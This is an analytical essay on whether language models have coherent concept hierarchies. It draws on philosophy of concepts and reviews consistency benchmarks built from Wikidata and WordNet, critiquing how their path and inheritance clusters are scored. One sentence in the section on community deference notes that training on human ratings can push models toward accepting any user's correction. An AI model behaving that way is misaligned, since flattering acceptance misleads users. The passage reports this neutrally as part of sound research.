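A hierarchy requires relations between concepts, so finding a feature for one concept is not enough. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that ordinary probing recovers concepts, such as "cat", rather than propositions, such as "the cat sat on the mat". An is-a edge is a proposition, such as "a surgeon is a medical specialist". Probes for "surgeon" and "medical specialist" could both succeed in a model that never connected the two. Evidence for the edge has to show that the model relates them, for example that changing its state for "surgeon" changes which rules about specialists it applies.

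Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a similar account, which he contrasts with the view that models work entirely by memorising and looking up answers. To count as a representation, a state must carry information that the system can exploit, help cause the behaviour, and make the behaviour robust, which means that it survives small changes in circumstances. The behaviour doesn't have to succeed. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down relative to the compass will reliably get lost, but they are still using a map. Similarly, a model whose answers consistently contradict Wikidata could still be using a well-ordered hierarchy. Yetman leaves open whether such representations are concepts, so his conditions have to be combined with one of the other accounts.

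### Patterns in behaviour

Daniel Dennett thought that we often do not need to look for an inner state of this kind. On his view, a system has beliefs if treating it as having them lets us predict what it will do. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. He argued that the patterns it picks out are real when they let us describe the behaviour more briefly than by listing all of it, even if the description has exceptions.

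We can make this exact for a hierarchy. Take a chain of ten concepts and ask, for every ordered pair, whether one is a kind of the other. There are 90 questions, so a plain list of the answers takes 90 bits. The alternative is to name an ordering of the ten concepts and then list the answers that depart from it. With *k* departures, this takes about

log₂(10!) + log₂(91) + log₂ C(90, *k*) bits,

where the terms give the ordering, the number of departures, and which answers they are. A model with no departures needs about 28 bits. One with nine departures needs about 68, so the hierarchy still describes it more briefly than the list does. At 18 departures, a fifth of the answers, the saving has gone.

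To count as the model's own, an ordering of concepts has to explain the model's answers better than simpler rules do, such as the rule that the model says "yes" whenever a sentence sounds familiar. It should also predict answers that weren't used to choose it. Describing the answers briefly is not enough, because a model that always answers "yes" is even easier to describe and has no hierarchy.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that behaviour alone doesn't identify the mechanism behind it, and that a model's output may fit human behaviour well under one way of relating the two but not under another. Their subject is whether models can explain human thinking, but the warning also applies here. Dennett could accept it and still say that two systems with the same pattern have the same concepts, whatever their mechanisms. Ruling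 out memorisation, however, requires testing new cases or looking inside the model.

### What the community contributes

Putnam's elm and beech example shows that a person's own knowledge may not determine what their words mean. He argued that ordinary speakers defer to tree experts, and that this is enough for their word "elm" to mean elms. In an example from Tyler Burge, a patient makes a classification mistake when he tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. In Burge's view, the patient had the concept of arthritis all along and had a false belief about it.

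Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether this reasoning extends to language models. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete (Gödel proved it). When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though he knows nothing else about him. Ants that happened to trace the same words in the sand would say nothing, because they don't belong, as Luke does, to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore argue that a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't settle whether its words refer, and that we need to ask whether models belong to our linguistic community in the relevant sense.

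*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that speakers borrow a word's reference only if they intend to use the word as others do, a condition it takes from Saul Kripke. Mandelkern and Linzen had already discussed such a condition. They suggest that an implicit intention, of the kind we ascribe to small children, may be enough, and leave open whether models have one. Training may also matter. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), Søgaard surveys positions on this debate and separates those that attribute meaning to language models in general from those that attribute it only to chatbots trained on feedback.

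If the community does fix the meanings of the model's words, the reference graph, Wikidata, is a partial record of those meanings and not merely an external standard. Model B's denial then looks like a mistake about a concept the model has, like the patient's remark about his thigh. Agreement with the graph would measure how well the model understands its own concepts.

But the graph only records usage, including errors. Mandelkern and Linzen also accept that a model may belong to many communities at once, so Model B might be wrong by the standards of Wikidata's editors but right by those of a hospital.

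More importantly, reference requires very little knowledge. Luke can refer to Peano even though his only belief about him is false. A model could likewise refer to surgeons and to medical specialists without placing either above the other in a hierarchy. The community may determine what the model's answers are about, and therefore which of them are true, but it can't organise them for the model. So agreement still measures correctness, while consistency and stability still measure organisation. Mandelkern and Linzen do consider a minimal requirement, that a speaker who can't recognise elms must at least infer that an elm is a tree. This would make a few is-a edges necessary for referring to elms, but not a substantial hierarchy.

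Deference is hard to test in a chatbot. The patient accepts a correction because it comes from a doctor, but a model that accepts any correction from any user isn't deferring to experts. Training on human ratings can push models toward accepting any correction, since it rewards answers people like.

### Recombining concepts

Gareth Evans proposed a condition on having concepts, the generality constraint, that bears directly on how they are organised. Under this constraint, someone who can think that Anna is a surgeon and that Ben is tired can also think that Anna is tired and that Ben is a surgeon, whether or not they believe it. A person who could say "a surgeon is a medical specialist" but could do nothing else with the word "surgeon" would have learned the phrase without learning the concept.

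Applied to a hierarchy, the constraint suggests testing edges in combinations that nobody is likely to have written down. One such question is "If every surgeon in Oslo owned a green kayak, would every pediatric surgeon in Oslo own a kayak?" The model can't have memorised the answer, so it needs the surgeon hierarchy. A fluent sentence about surgeons and kayaks would show very little. The conclusion has to be right, and it has to stay right when the question is about cellos instead of kayaks. A model that had learned the edge only in its usual sentence would fail this test.

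Shea also starts from representations that people can freely recombine, though he allows that human concepts might turn out not to have this property. Sarah Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, draws a stricter requirement from his work. When someone considers planting lavender by the front door, the concept calls up how lavender looks and smells, and where it grows well. Fisher argues that language models can't run such simulations because they have no senses, so they lack concepts in this full sense. Shea agrees that this is a deep difference from human thinking, but he doesn't think having concepts requires such simulations. He adds that a model may learn the arrangement of colours from text, which might count as a limited sensory system. Fisher's requirement seems irrelevant to most is-a edges, since people can work out that a pediatric surgeon is a medical specialist without imagining a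 sight or smell. Fisher leaves open whether models can reason abstractly.

### Standards for beliefs

The most developed standards for attributing mental states to a model from its activations concern beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether an internal state represents a sentence as true: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A model can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. A model can believe an is-a edge, so the criteria apply to edges fairly directly, but applying them to concepts and whole hierarchies takes more care.

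Accuracy means that what researchers read from the model's state should mostly be true, on subjects where the model should be able to answer correctly. Herrmann and Levinstein want true beliefs to help explain why models perform well. For concepts, this standard should cover only clear cases. A model that classifies bakers as surgeons probably lacks the concept of a surgeon. But if every edge had to be accurate, a model whose edges consistently differed from a reference graph could not, by definition, have a hierarchy.

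Accuracy alone is also a poor guide. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model believed a statement. The probes were over 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts. When the researchers added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had found something that coincided with truth in the original data.

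Coherence is the criterion for belief that carries over best to concept hierarchies. It requires beliefs to be consistent with one another, to survive rewording, and to extend to combinations of sentences. For a hierarchy, the model must accept the deductive closure of its edges and reject their converses. Researchers can test this without knowing which answers are true, just as they can reject "the number of stars is both even and odd" without counting stars. But Herrmann and Levinstein warn that coherence is too weak to identify beliefs, because other properties of sentences are also coherent, such as being true in some other possible world or being what most Westerners believe. Hierarchies have a similar problem. Wikidata's surgeon edges are coherent, so a model that had merely memorised them and their closure would be coherent too.

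Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs should work for geography, arithmetic and every other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, since a separate code for each subject would be of little use to researchers. A model doesn't need to meet it to have a particular hierarchy. It might organise medicine well and furniture badly, as many people do. But if the same internal relation joined "surgeon" to "medical specialist" and "armchair" to "chair", that would be good evidence that the model has a general is-a relation and not just a collection of facts.

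The last standard, use, requires the model to use the state in producing its output. This standard also applies to edges, and may be easier to test for them than for beliefs in general. When researchers change a model's representation of a noun from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely than "are". The effects of changing a belief are harder to predict because they depend on everything else the model is doing. The effects of changing an is-a edge fall between these two in predictability. If researchers break the edge between "surgeon" and "medical specialist", the model should stop applying rules about specialists to surgeons, but its use of rules about dentists should not change. The test also has to cover more than definitions, because a model can define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

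Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to add a standard for stability over time. They see little reason to demand stability while developers are still changing a model's weights, but think it may be reasonable within a single conversation. A hierarchy probably also needs to be stable across conversations. If a model reversed the order of "surgeon" and "medical specialist" from one conversation to the next, with the same weights and no new information, it would be odd to credit the model with either order.

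### Charity and its limits

Donald Davidson argued that we can interpret an unfamiliar speaker only if we assume that most of their beliefs are true and fit together. On Herrmann and Levinstein's account of the argument, isolated "beliefs" that didn't cohere with one another wouldn't really be beliefs. The same reasoning applies to concepts. Model C contradicted itself once in four answers, but we could still say what it seemed to mean by "surgeon" and where it went wrong. If its answers had changed with every rewording, so that surgeons were sometimes people and sometimes buildings, we would have no reason to say that it had a badly organised concept of a surgeon rather than a different concept or none. A model can be quite inconsistent without reaching that point, and human categories are not perfectly stable either.

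Davidson's assumption of truth also limits how far a model can consistently disagree with us. If a model coherently denied that surgeons are people, that they operate and that they treat patients, we would conclude that its word "surgeon" meant something else. Similarity of role leads to the same conclusion. A model therefore needs some agreement with us for its answers to be about surgeons, and some consistency to have a view about them. Beyond these minimums, agreement and consistency can vary independently, so Model B's coherence and its disagreement with the graph are separate facts.

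An overly charitable interpreter can make any set of answers coherent by assuming enough special senses of words. For example, Model C's contradiction disappears if "medical specialist" means "specialist who treats adults" whenever a question mentions children. But each extra sense makes our description of the model longer, so it should have to predict something new. If Model C really used the term this way, it would also deny that a pediatric cardiologist is a medical specialist. If it instead says that a pediatric cardiologist is one, the special sense explains only the answer it was invented to explain.

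## How do consistency tests separate incoherence from disagreement?

To test a model for contradictions, researchers need questions and a rule for which sets of answers conflict. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues at IBM took both from Wikidata for the most detailed tests of concept hierarchies, which they published in 2024 and expanded in 2025. These tests separate incoherence from disagreement fairly well when all the questions in a cluster concern one edge, but badly when a cluster covers a chain of edges, because a model that only disagrees with Wikidata about one edge can then look incoherent.

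### Earlier tests

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, scored consistency separately from accuracy. They collected 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns for 38 relations and tested whether BERT and similar models gave the same answer to every paraphrase. A model that answered NBC for "Seinfeld premiered on ___" and ABC for "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" would be inconsistent, whichever answer is right. They compared all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of wordings for a fact with *n* wordings, and used only relations with a single right answer.

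The large version of BERT did best, giving matching answers on 61.1 percent of pairs, even though the researchers restricted its choices to a list of suitable answers. High consistency can also come with low accuracy. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation was 100 percent consistent but only 23.1 percent accurate. Elazar and colleagues also trained the smaller BERT to answer paraphrases alike. When they did this without the accompanying ordinary language training, its consistency rose from 58.2 to 80.8 percent, but its accuracy fell from 45.6 to 16.9 percent.

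Paraphrases test one fact at a time, whereas a hierarchy also needs rules that connect different facts. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, noticed a problem with scoring such rules. A model that never accepts a rule's premises can never break the rule, so it looks consistent for free. They therefore proposed two rates:

- global violation = cases where the model breaks a rule ÷ all cases
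- conditional violation = cases where the model breaks a rule ÷ cases where it accepts the premises of a rule

A model's rate of rule violations can be much higher when it is calculated only over cases where the rules apply. One test used a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The model broke transitivity rules on 4.5 percent of all sentence triples, but on 14.8 percent of the triples where the rules applied.

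Other researchers applied such rules to the is-a relation. Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, found that BERT's predictions did not fully obey transitivity. Guerin and Chemla (2023) tested whether models reject an is-a statement when its terms are reversed. They argued that a model can complete "A robin is a ..." from word associations alone, and that testing both directions helps to expose this.

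In *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023) chose follow-up questions based on each model's earlier answers. They took 100 everyday things, such as "dog" and "shoe", and asked BERT, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about the broader and narrower concepts that WordNet lists for each. To test asymmetry, they reversed only the relations that the model had affirmed. If it had accepted that a sandal is a type of shoe, they asked whether a shoe is a type of sandal. To test transitivity, they asked whether a sandal is footwear only if the model had accepted that a sandal is a shoe and that a shoe is footwear. All four models broke both rules some of the time.

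This design doesn't penalize a model for rejecting one of WordNet's edges, which matters because people reject some of them too. Six members of the research group answered a sample of the questions and accepted 88 percent of the edges to broader concepts. Shani and colleagues also checked that the GPT models weren't agreeing with everything. The models answered "yes" to none of the questions about 200 random pairs, such as whether a dishwasher is a type of tent. But the test's questions depended on WordNet, so it could not detect a contradiction among edges that a model accepted and WordNet lacked.

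### How the IBM clusters work

The 2025 version of the IBM method runs as follows:

1. The researchers choose a top concept, one property, and 10 to 20 narrow concepts by hand. A program extracts the part of Wikidata that connects them.
2. The program computes the deductive closure. It also picks pairs of concepts with no edge between them, to supply questions whose expected answer is "no".
3. Several language models write paraphrases of "A is a subconcept of B", and the researchers keep wordings that the models agree are equivalent.
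4. The researchers insert real concepts into these wordings and check again across models. This removes wordings that don't suit a subject. "Is every orthopedic surgeon a surgeon?" is a normal question, but "Is every algebra a mathematics?" is not.
5. The program groups the questions into clusters, and each model answers every question with "yes" or "no".

The 2024 version used four fixed wordings and skipped the checks across models.

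Most clusters test one edge, usually in four wordings. The edge may come from Wikidata, reverse one that does, or be an invented link between unrelated concepts, such as surgeon and hypnotherapist. Path clusters test several edges along a chain, including implied ones. Inheritance clusters combine an edge with a property, for example that surgeons work in the field of surgery.

Uceda-Sosa and colleagues then sort each cluster into one of three categories. A cluster shows consistent agreement if all its answers match the graph and consistent disagreement if they all contradict it. If the answers are mixed, the cluster is inconsistent, whatever the graph contains. The researchers also split consistent disagreement into cases where the model denies an edge in the graph and cases where it affirms one that the graph lacks.

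In 2024 they had called a uniformly wrong cluster "incomplete", assuming that the model lacked some knowledge. The newer term allows that the graph may be wrong. For a single edge, the three results separate incoherence from disagreement as intended. Model B from the earlier example, which denies that surgeons are medical specialists, would answer "no" to every wording, which counts as consistent disagreement.

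### What the models answered

The 2024 study tested nine models on 119 clusters about medical specialists. Overall, the models were inconsistent on 9 to 41 percent of the clusters. The table gives results for five models, with the published percentages for each type of cluster converted to counts.

| Model | Mixed edge clusters (of 96) | Mixed path clusters (of 12) | Mixed inheritance clusters (of 11) | Uniformly wrong edge clusters | Published total | Total with facts in the prompt |
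|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 39 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 41.2% | 14.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 22 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 26.9% | 10.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 22 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 25.2% | 10.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 9.2% | 5.0% |

The published 2024 totals for "inconsistent" clusters match the counts only if they include uniformly wrong clusters, which are cases of consistent disagreement. For Flan-T5-XL, 39 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 49, which is 41.2 percent of 119. Leaving out the four uniformly wrong clusters lowers the figure to 37.8 percent. The effect is small, but the total mixes incoherence with disagreement, which the test is supposed to separate.

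The last column shows a second run, in which the researchers added to the prompt the facts that models had missed. Inconsistency fell to between 5 and 14 percent. Since these facts were the cluster questions turned into statements, the prompt contained many of the answers almost word for word. The improvement shows that models can use a hierarchy given in the prompt, but it is weak evidence about any hierarchy they had before. Some results got worse. Mistral 7B gave mixed answers on six edge clusters with the facts in its prompt, up from four without them. On a small finance hierarchy, the proportion of clusters with mixed answers rose from 6.0 to 10.7 percent for Llama 2 70B, though Uceda-Sosa and colleagues thought the finance results too small to be statistically significant.

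The 2025 study asked over 30,000 questions across eight domains, including dishes, software, natural disasters and music genres. Eleven models from the DeepSeek, Llama, Granite and Mistral families gave mixed answers on about 10 percent of clusters. They consistently disagreed with Wikidata on about 2 percent, and no model exceeded 6 percent in any domain. In about 85 percent of these disagreements, the model denied an edge that Wikidata contains.

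If mixed clusters really do contain contradictions, these figures mean that models contradict themselves about five times as often as they coherently hold a different view.

### Eight patterns of answers

Consistency tests on path clusters often don't separate incoherence from disagreement. If a model gives the same answer to every wording of a question, there are eight possible patterns of answers to "Is A a B?", "Is B a C?" and "Is A a C?". Transitivity rules out only the one in which the model answers yes to the first two questions and no to the third. For each of the other seven, the table lists concepts for which all three answers are true, so the pattern can't be a contradiction. The last column gives invented results for a model tested on 100 paths.

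| A is a B | B is a C | A is a C | True of (A, B, C) | IBM result | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | pediatric surgeon, surgeon, medical specialist | consistent agreement | 80 |
| yes | yes | no | impossible | inconsistent | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | pediatric surgeon, surgeon, children's doctor | inconsistent | 4 |
| yes | no | no | pediatric surgeon, surgeon, psychiatrist | inconsistent | 6 |
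| no | yes | yes | cardiologist, surgeon, medical specialist | inconsistent | 3 |
| no | yes | no | librarian, surgeon, medical specialist | inconsistent | 1 |
| no | no | yes | cardiologist, librarian, medical specialist | inconsistent | 1 |
| no | no | no | surgeon, librarian, violinist | consistent disagreement | 3 |

The IBM rule counts a model as consistent only if it accepts every edge in the path or rejects every edge. It therefore marks all six mixed patterns as inconsistent, although five of them contain no contradiction. As a result, the score partly measures agreement with the graph, which it was meant to exclude.

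Model B accepts that a pediatric surgeon is a surgeon, but denies that either is a medical specialist. This counts as consistent disagreement on the edge cluster for "surgeon" and "medical specialist", but on the path cluster the pattern of yes, no, no counts as inconsistency. The same would happen on every other path through the disputed edge, so one coherent disagreement near the top of a hierarchy could produce dozens of "inconsistent" clusters.

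The invented model is inconsistent on 17 of the 100 paths by the IBM rule, but it contradicts itself on only two. It accepts both premises on 82 paths, so its conditional violation rate, as Li and colleagues define it, is 2/82, or 2.4 percent.

Some of the actual clusters may be even less informative. *Using KGs to test knowledge consistency in LLMs*, Rosariou's documentation for the 2025 benchmark, gives an example of a path cluster whose questions ask whether an orthopedic surgeon is a kind of surgeon, medical specialist, and medical occupation. None asks whether a surgeon is a medical specialist. Without that question, no combination of answers can violate transitivity, yet any mix of yes and no answers counts as inconsistent.

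The earlier Models B and C would give identical answers to a cluster of this form, since both accept that a pediatric surgeon is a surgeon and deny that a pediatric surgeon is a medical specialist. Only Model C contradicts itself, because it also accepts that every surgeon is a medical specialist, but the cluster doesn't ask about that. The 2025 paper describes path clusters as covering both the premises and the conclusion, so this example may not be typical of the whole benchmark.

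The scoring can also miss contradictions because it never compares clusters with each other. Suppose a model accepts every wording of "a surgeon is a medical specialist" and every wording of "a medical specialist is a surgeon". The scoring records one consistent agreement, one consistent disagreement, and no inconsistency. But unless the model treats the two terms as names for the same set, it has contradicted itself by placing each concept strictly below the other.

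Researchers could fix most of this without new kinds of questions. They would first record, for each edge, whether the model gives the same answer to every wording. Using only the edges with consistent answers, they would then find the triples where the model accepts both premises and count how often it denies the conclusion. They could test converses the same way. Disagreement with Wikidata would then be a separate figure that no longer affects the others.

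### The same problem with inheritance

An inheritance cluster asks whether A is a B, whether B has a property, and whether A has it. Again there are eight patterns, and strict inheritance forbids only yes, yes, no. A model that denies that surgeons in general operate on bones, but accepts this of orthopedic surgeons, has answered yes, no, yes, and it is right. A model that denies that librarians are surgeons, accepts that surgeons operate, and denies that librarians do has answered no, yes, no, and it is also right. The remaining mixed patterns are coherent too:

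- Yes, no, no: orthopedic surgeons are surgeons, and neither group repairs violins for a living.
- No, yes, yes: librarians are not surgeons, but both groups have jobs.
- No, no, yes: librarians are not surgeons, and only librarians catalogue books.

With inheritance, even the forbidden pattern can be reasonable, because many properties have exceptions. Most people would accept that pizza has cheese as an ingredient and that pizza marinara is a kind of pizza, but pizza marinara has no cheese. Accepting the first statement would be a mistake if it meant "every pizza has cheese", but the benchmark asks whether statements such as "surgeon works on the field of surgery" are true, without adding "every". By Rosariou's count, 178 of the benchmark's 452 inheritance clusters are about dishes and their ingredients.

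Shani and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking about a property of a narrower concept only after the model had accepted that property for the broader one. But they took the is-a edges from WordNet, so a model that rejected an edge could still lose credit for a coherent answer.

### How much of the total is affected

Path and inheritance clusters make up only 23 of the 119 clusters in the 2024 study and 1,027 of the 6,891 in the 2025 benchmark, by its documentation's count. (The 2025 paper gives lower counts for music and software, and a total of 6,145.) Most of Flan-T5-XL's inconsistency in the 2024 study came from single-edge clusters, where the eight-pattern problem doesn't arise.

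The more consistent models show a different pattern. Of Mistral 7B's eleven mixed clusters, seven were path or inheritance clusters. Among edge clusters alone, its share of mixed clusters falls from 9.2 to 4.2 percent. Seven of the nine models had mixed answers on exactly two path clusters, and seven had mixed answers on exactly four inheritance clusters, although the models differed greatly on single edges. The paper doesn't identify the clusters, but if they were the same across models, the most likely cause would be the questions themselves.

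Uceda-Sosa and colleagues report the 2025 results by model and domain, but not by type of cluster. If the newer models gave mixed answers on path and inheritance clusters as often as most of the 2024 models did (6 of 23), these clusters would contribute about four of the ten percentage points. This is a rough guess. The true contribution could be much smaller or larger, and some of it would be real contradiction. The single-edge clusters remain the better evidence of incoherence, provided their wordings mean the same thing.

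### Do the wordings mean the same?

In ordinary English, someone may answer "yes" to "Is a bird a flying animal?" and "no" to "Is every bird a flying animal?" without contradiction, because the first question can be about birds in general. The 2024 questions included both forms. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the models to answer "yes" only if a statement held for every instance, and by including 11 sample questions in the prompt. A model that ignored this instruction would be making a mistake, but that wouldn't show that its concepts were disordered.

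Another difficulty is that a person can belong to two unrelated categories. When the researchers asked whether an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is an infection control physician, Mixtral answered that such a surgeon might work in infection control, but not as their main field. The researchers accepted that this was technically correct but marked it as inconsistent, because Mixtral had answered a plain "no" to dozens of similar questions about other pairs of occupations. Those answers don't contradict this one, because they are about different pairs.

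The 2025 wordings are closer in meaning. They ask whether A is a "subconcept", a "type" or a "subcategory" of B, or whether every kind of A is also a B. But language models both wrote and checked them, whereas Elazar and colleagues had used human checkers, who confirmed 95.5 percent of the sampled paraphrases. If models treat two wordings differently, the model checks tend to discard one of them, which removes some of the inconsistency the benchmark is meant to measure. This would make the 10 percent an underestimate, while ambiguous wordings that survived the checks would make it an overestimate, and nobody has measured either effect.

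The figure also depends on how many easy questions the benchmark contains. About half of the documented clusters (3,513 of 6,891) ask about concepts with no edge between them in either direction. If models always gave consistent answers on these, an overall inconsistency rate of 10 percent would mean about 20 percent on the rest. The same models would look more consistent on a benchmark with twice as many unrelated pairs.

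### Constant answers and constant denials

A model that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent on every cluster, as the constant baseline was for Elazar and colleagues. The three-way classification detects this by marking the model as in consistent disagreement wherever the expected answer is "no", which is 68 percent of the 2025 clusters. A model that always answers "no" would be in consistent disagreement on the other 32 percent. The tested models were in consistent disagreement on only about 2 percent, so none of them can have been answering at random or giving one answer to everything. The consistency rate means little on its own, so reports of it should include the disagreement rate.

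A weaker habit of saying "no" is harder to rule out. About 85 percent of the consistent disagreements were denials of a Wikidata edge, though only 32 percent of clusters tested such an edge. These proportions imply that models uniformly denied about 5 percent of the clusters where the expected answer was "yes", and uniformly affirmed less than half a percent of those where it was "no". A rival set of concepts could produce this imbalance, but so could a cautious rule of denying any link the model doesn't recognise. The imbalance could also arise because many of the invented links were too absurd for any model to affirm.

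Uniform denial is therefore weak evidence that a model has a view of its own, and in this respect the older term "incomplete" had some merit. Affirming an edge that Wikidata lacks would be stronger evidence, because it gives the concept a definite place in the hierarchy. The evidence would be stronger still if the model also affirmed the edge's consequences.

Even a real disagreement may be about what a word means rather than about the facts. In *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, Allen and Groth (2025) gave nine models 250 Wikidata statements, each with a related Wikipedia passage, and asked them to judge each statement and explain why. Individual models rejected between 10.4 and 50.4 percent of the statements. GPT-4o then read the explanations and classified between about a quarter and a half of each model's rejections as disputes about meaning. For example,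 Claude 3 Haiku rejected the statement that chocolate is made from sugar because it took "made from" to cover only primary ingredients. Allen and Groth warn that no person had checked the classifications, and that an explanation may reflect some other error. The statements also covered many relations besides is-a. Still, asking for a reason seems a sensible addition to the IBM method, which collects only "yes" and "no" answers.

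The graph also limits which disagreements can come up. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues chose their narrow concepts partly to avoid obscure ones, and every question uses Wikidata's categories. If a model grouped occupations by who bears the risk when something goes wrong, no cluster would include that grouping, and the model would look consistent or inconsistent for unrelated reasons.

### Finding doubtful edges

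Uceda-Sosa and colleagues also used the models' answers to look for mistakes in Wikidata. They reasoned that if a whole domain were wrong, many models would consistently disagree with it. But consistent disagreement was too rare, at about 2 percent, to help much. So they used the share of individual questions on which models contradicted Wikidata, whether or not the rest of the cluster was uniform. This measures agreement with Wikidata, so it can point to a dispute but can't show that any model has a coherent alternative.

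Music genres had the highest rates of inconsistency in all the models. They also had the longest clusters, which give stray errors more chances to break up a uniform set of answers. The 100 edges with the most disagreement accounted for 48.8 percent of all disagreements. Most of these edges were in three areas: English folk and country music, jamgrass, and Christmas genres such as carols and hymns. "Country music" can mean much the same as "folk music", but some Wikidata editors use it for a specific North American genre. A model that uses one sense for some questions and the other sense for the rest will give mixed answers, and it is unclear whether the fault lies with the model, the graph or the term.

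This concentration helps an editor, who can start with 100 edges out of thousands. Many of the 100 could come from a few bad links, because mistakes in edges carry over to the edges they imply. The eleven models learned from overlapping text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eleven independent opinions. The approach seems best suited to choosing what people should review, which is how Uceda-Sosa and colleagues present it. *Probing Knowledge Graph Reliability and Semantic Coherence with Language Models*, by Woo and Rayz, also uses language models to examine the coherence of graphs. *Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models*, by Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay, instead tests the models. Its automated tests combine equivalent questions with rules from a knowledge graph, and 19.2 percent of the generated inputs led to errors in the four models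 tested.

### Do larger and newer models do better?

Uceda-Sosa and colleagues (2025) report that larger and newer models were not much more consistent. They suggest that the inconsistency is rooted in the training data and design of current models, and that fixing it may require new architectures.

The evidence supports a more limited conclusion because none of these comparisons isolates the effect of model size. All three Granite models had 8 billion parameters and both Llama models had 70 billion, so only the version varied in those families. Size varied within the Mistral and DeepSeek families, but so did other things. The 2024 results on size are mixed. Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were less consistent than the smaller Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, while Flan-T5-XXL, at 34.5 percent, did better than the smaller Flan-T5-XL.

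There is also a simpler explanation for why very different models all ended up near 10 percent. Some clusters may contain ambiguous wordings, disputed edges or path questions where a mixed pattern is coherent. These clusters would produce mixed answers in good and bad models alike, making improvements hard to see. A better model might even score worse, because its answers would reflect more differences between wordings and contradict more of Wikidata's mistakes. Supporting the claim about architecture would require rescoring the answers with the conditional method and having people review a sample of the mixed clusters.

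Studies of smaller models give some reason to expect consistency to improve with scale. Elazar and colleagues found that the large version of each model was two to four percentage points more consistent than the base version. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compares versions of RoBERTa trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens, and finds that consistency across paraphrases rose steadily with the amount of data. The trend was less regular in Elazar and colleagues' tests, where a small model trained on 1 million tokens was more consistent than models trained on 10 or 100 million. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and they did different tasks, so the results can't show what happens at the scale of a 2026 model.

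Nobody appears to have published results for the IBM clusters on models released in 2026. The newest models in the 2025 study date from early that year. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models, acting as evaluators, accept the properties that models list for a concept, but its yes/no questions are about whether the concept "reliably has" those properties, not where the concept belongs in a hierarchy.

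## Does a model use a concept the same way in different tasks?

The IBM question clusters reword each question but always ask for a yes or a no. A model could pass them with a habit that works only on yes-or-no questions, such as accepting any two terms that often occur together. Stability across tasks is harder to achieve. If a model accepts every wording of "a cobra is a snake" and has a stable concept of a cobra, it should also give a cobra the features of a snake, pick "snake" over "hammer" as the closer match, and recognise a cobra from a description that doesn't name it. No single memorised sentence could supply answers in all these forms.

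Instability across tasks is also harder to prove than instability across paraphrases. A model that answers "yes" to one paraphrase of a question and "no" to another has contradicted itself, provided the two mean the same. There can be no such contradiction between a list of a cobra's features and a similarity rating of 5 out of 7, so researchers have to use each answer to estimate something that both depend on, then compare the estimates. They also need people's results on the same tasks to know how closely the estimates should match.

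### Three tasks from psychology

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, took 30 familiar concepts: 15 tools, such as "hammer", and 15 reptiles and amphibians, such as "cobra". They estimated how similar the concepts were with three tasks that psychologists use on people:

1. *Listing features.* Participants list features of each concept, such as "has a tail", and raters then check every feature against every concept. Each concept ends up with a row of ones and zeros, and the cosine distance between two rows measures how different the concepts are.
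2. *Choosing from triplets.* Participants see a word and choose which of two others is closer to it in meaning. An algorithm places the concepts in a three-dimensional space so that, as far as possible, the chosen word lies nearer than the rejected one.
3. *Rating pairs.* Participants rate the similarity of all 435 possible pairs from 1 to 7.

Each task yields a set of distances between the concepts. Suresh and colleagues compared these sets using the squared Procrustes correlation, which is related to the rotation method that Christiansen and colleagues applied to Wikidata. A value of 0.96 means that one set of distances accounts for 96 percent of the variation in the other.

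The human data came from different groups. Belgian students listed the features in Dutch in the early 2000s. In 2022 and 2023, 18 American online workers made 200 triplet choices each, and ten rated the pairs. GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, did all three tasks. It listed features five times for each concept, which gave 580 different features, and then answered a yes/no question about each of the 17,400 combinations of concept and feature.

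| Tasks compared | Shared variation, people | Shared variation, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| features and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| triplets and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

On the first two tasks, GPT-3's concept structures were closer to people's than to each other. The structure from its feature lists accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the structure from people's feature lists, and its triplet structure accounted for 80 percent of the variation in people's triplet structure. GPT-3's own two structures shared only 72 percent of their variation. Comparing each task only with human data would have missed this inconsistency between tasks.

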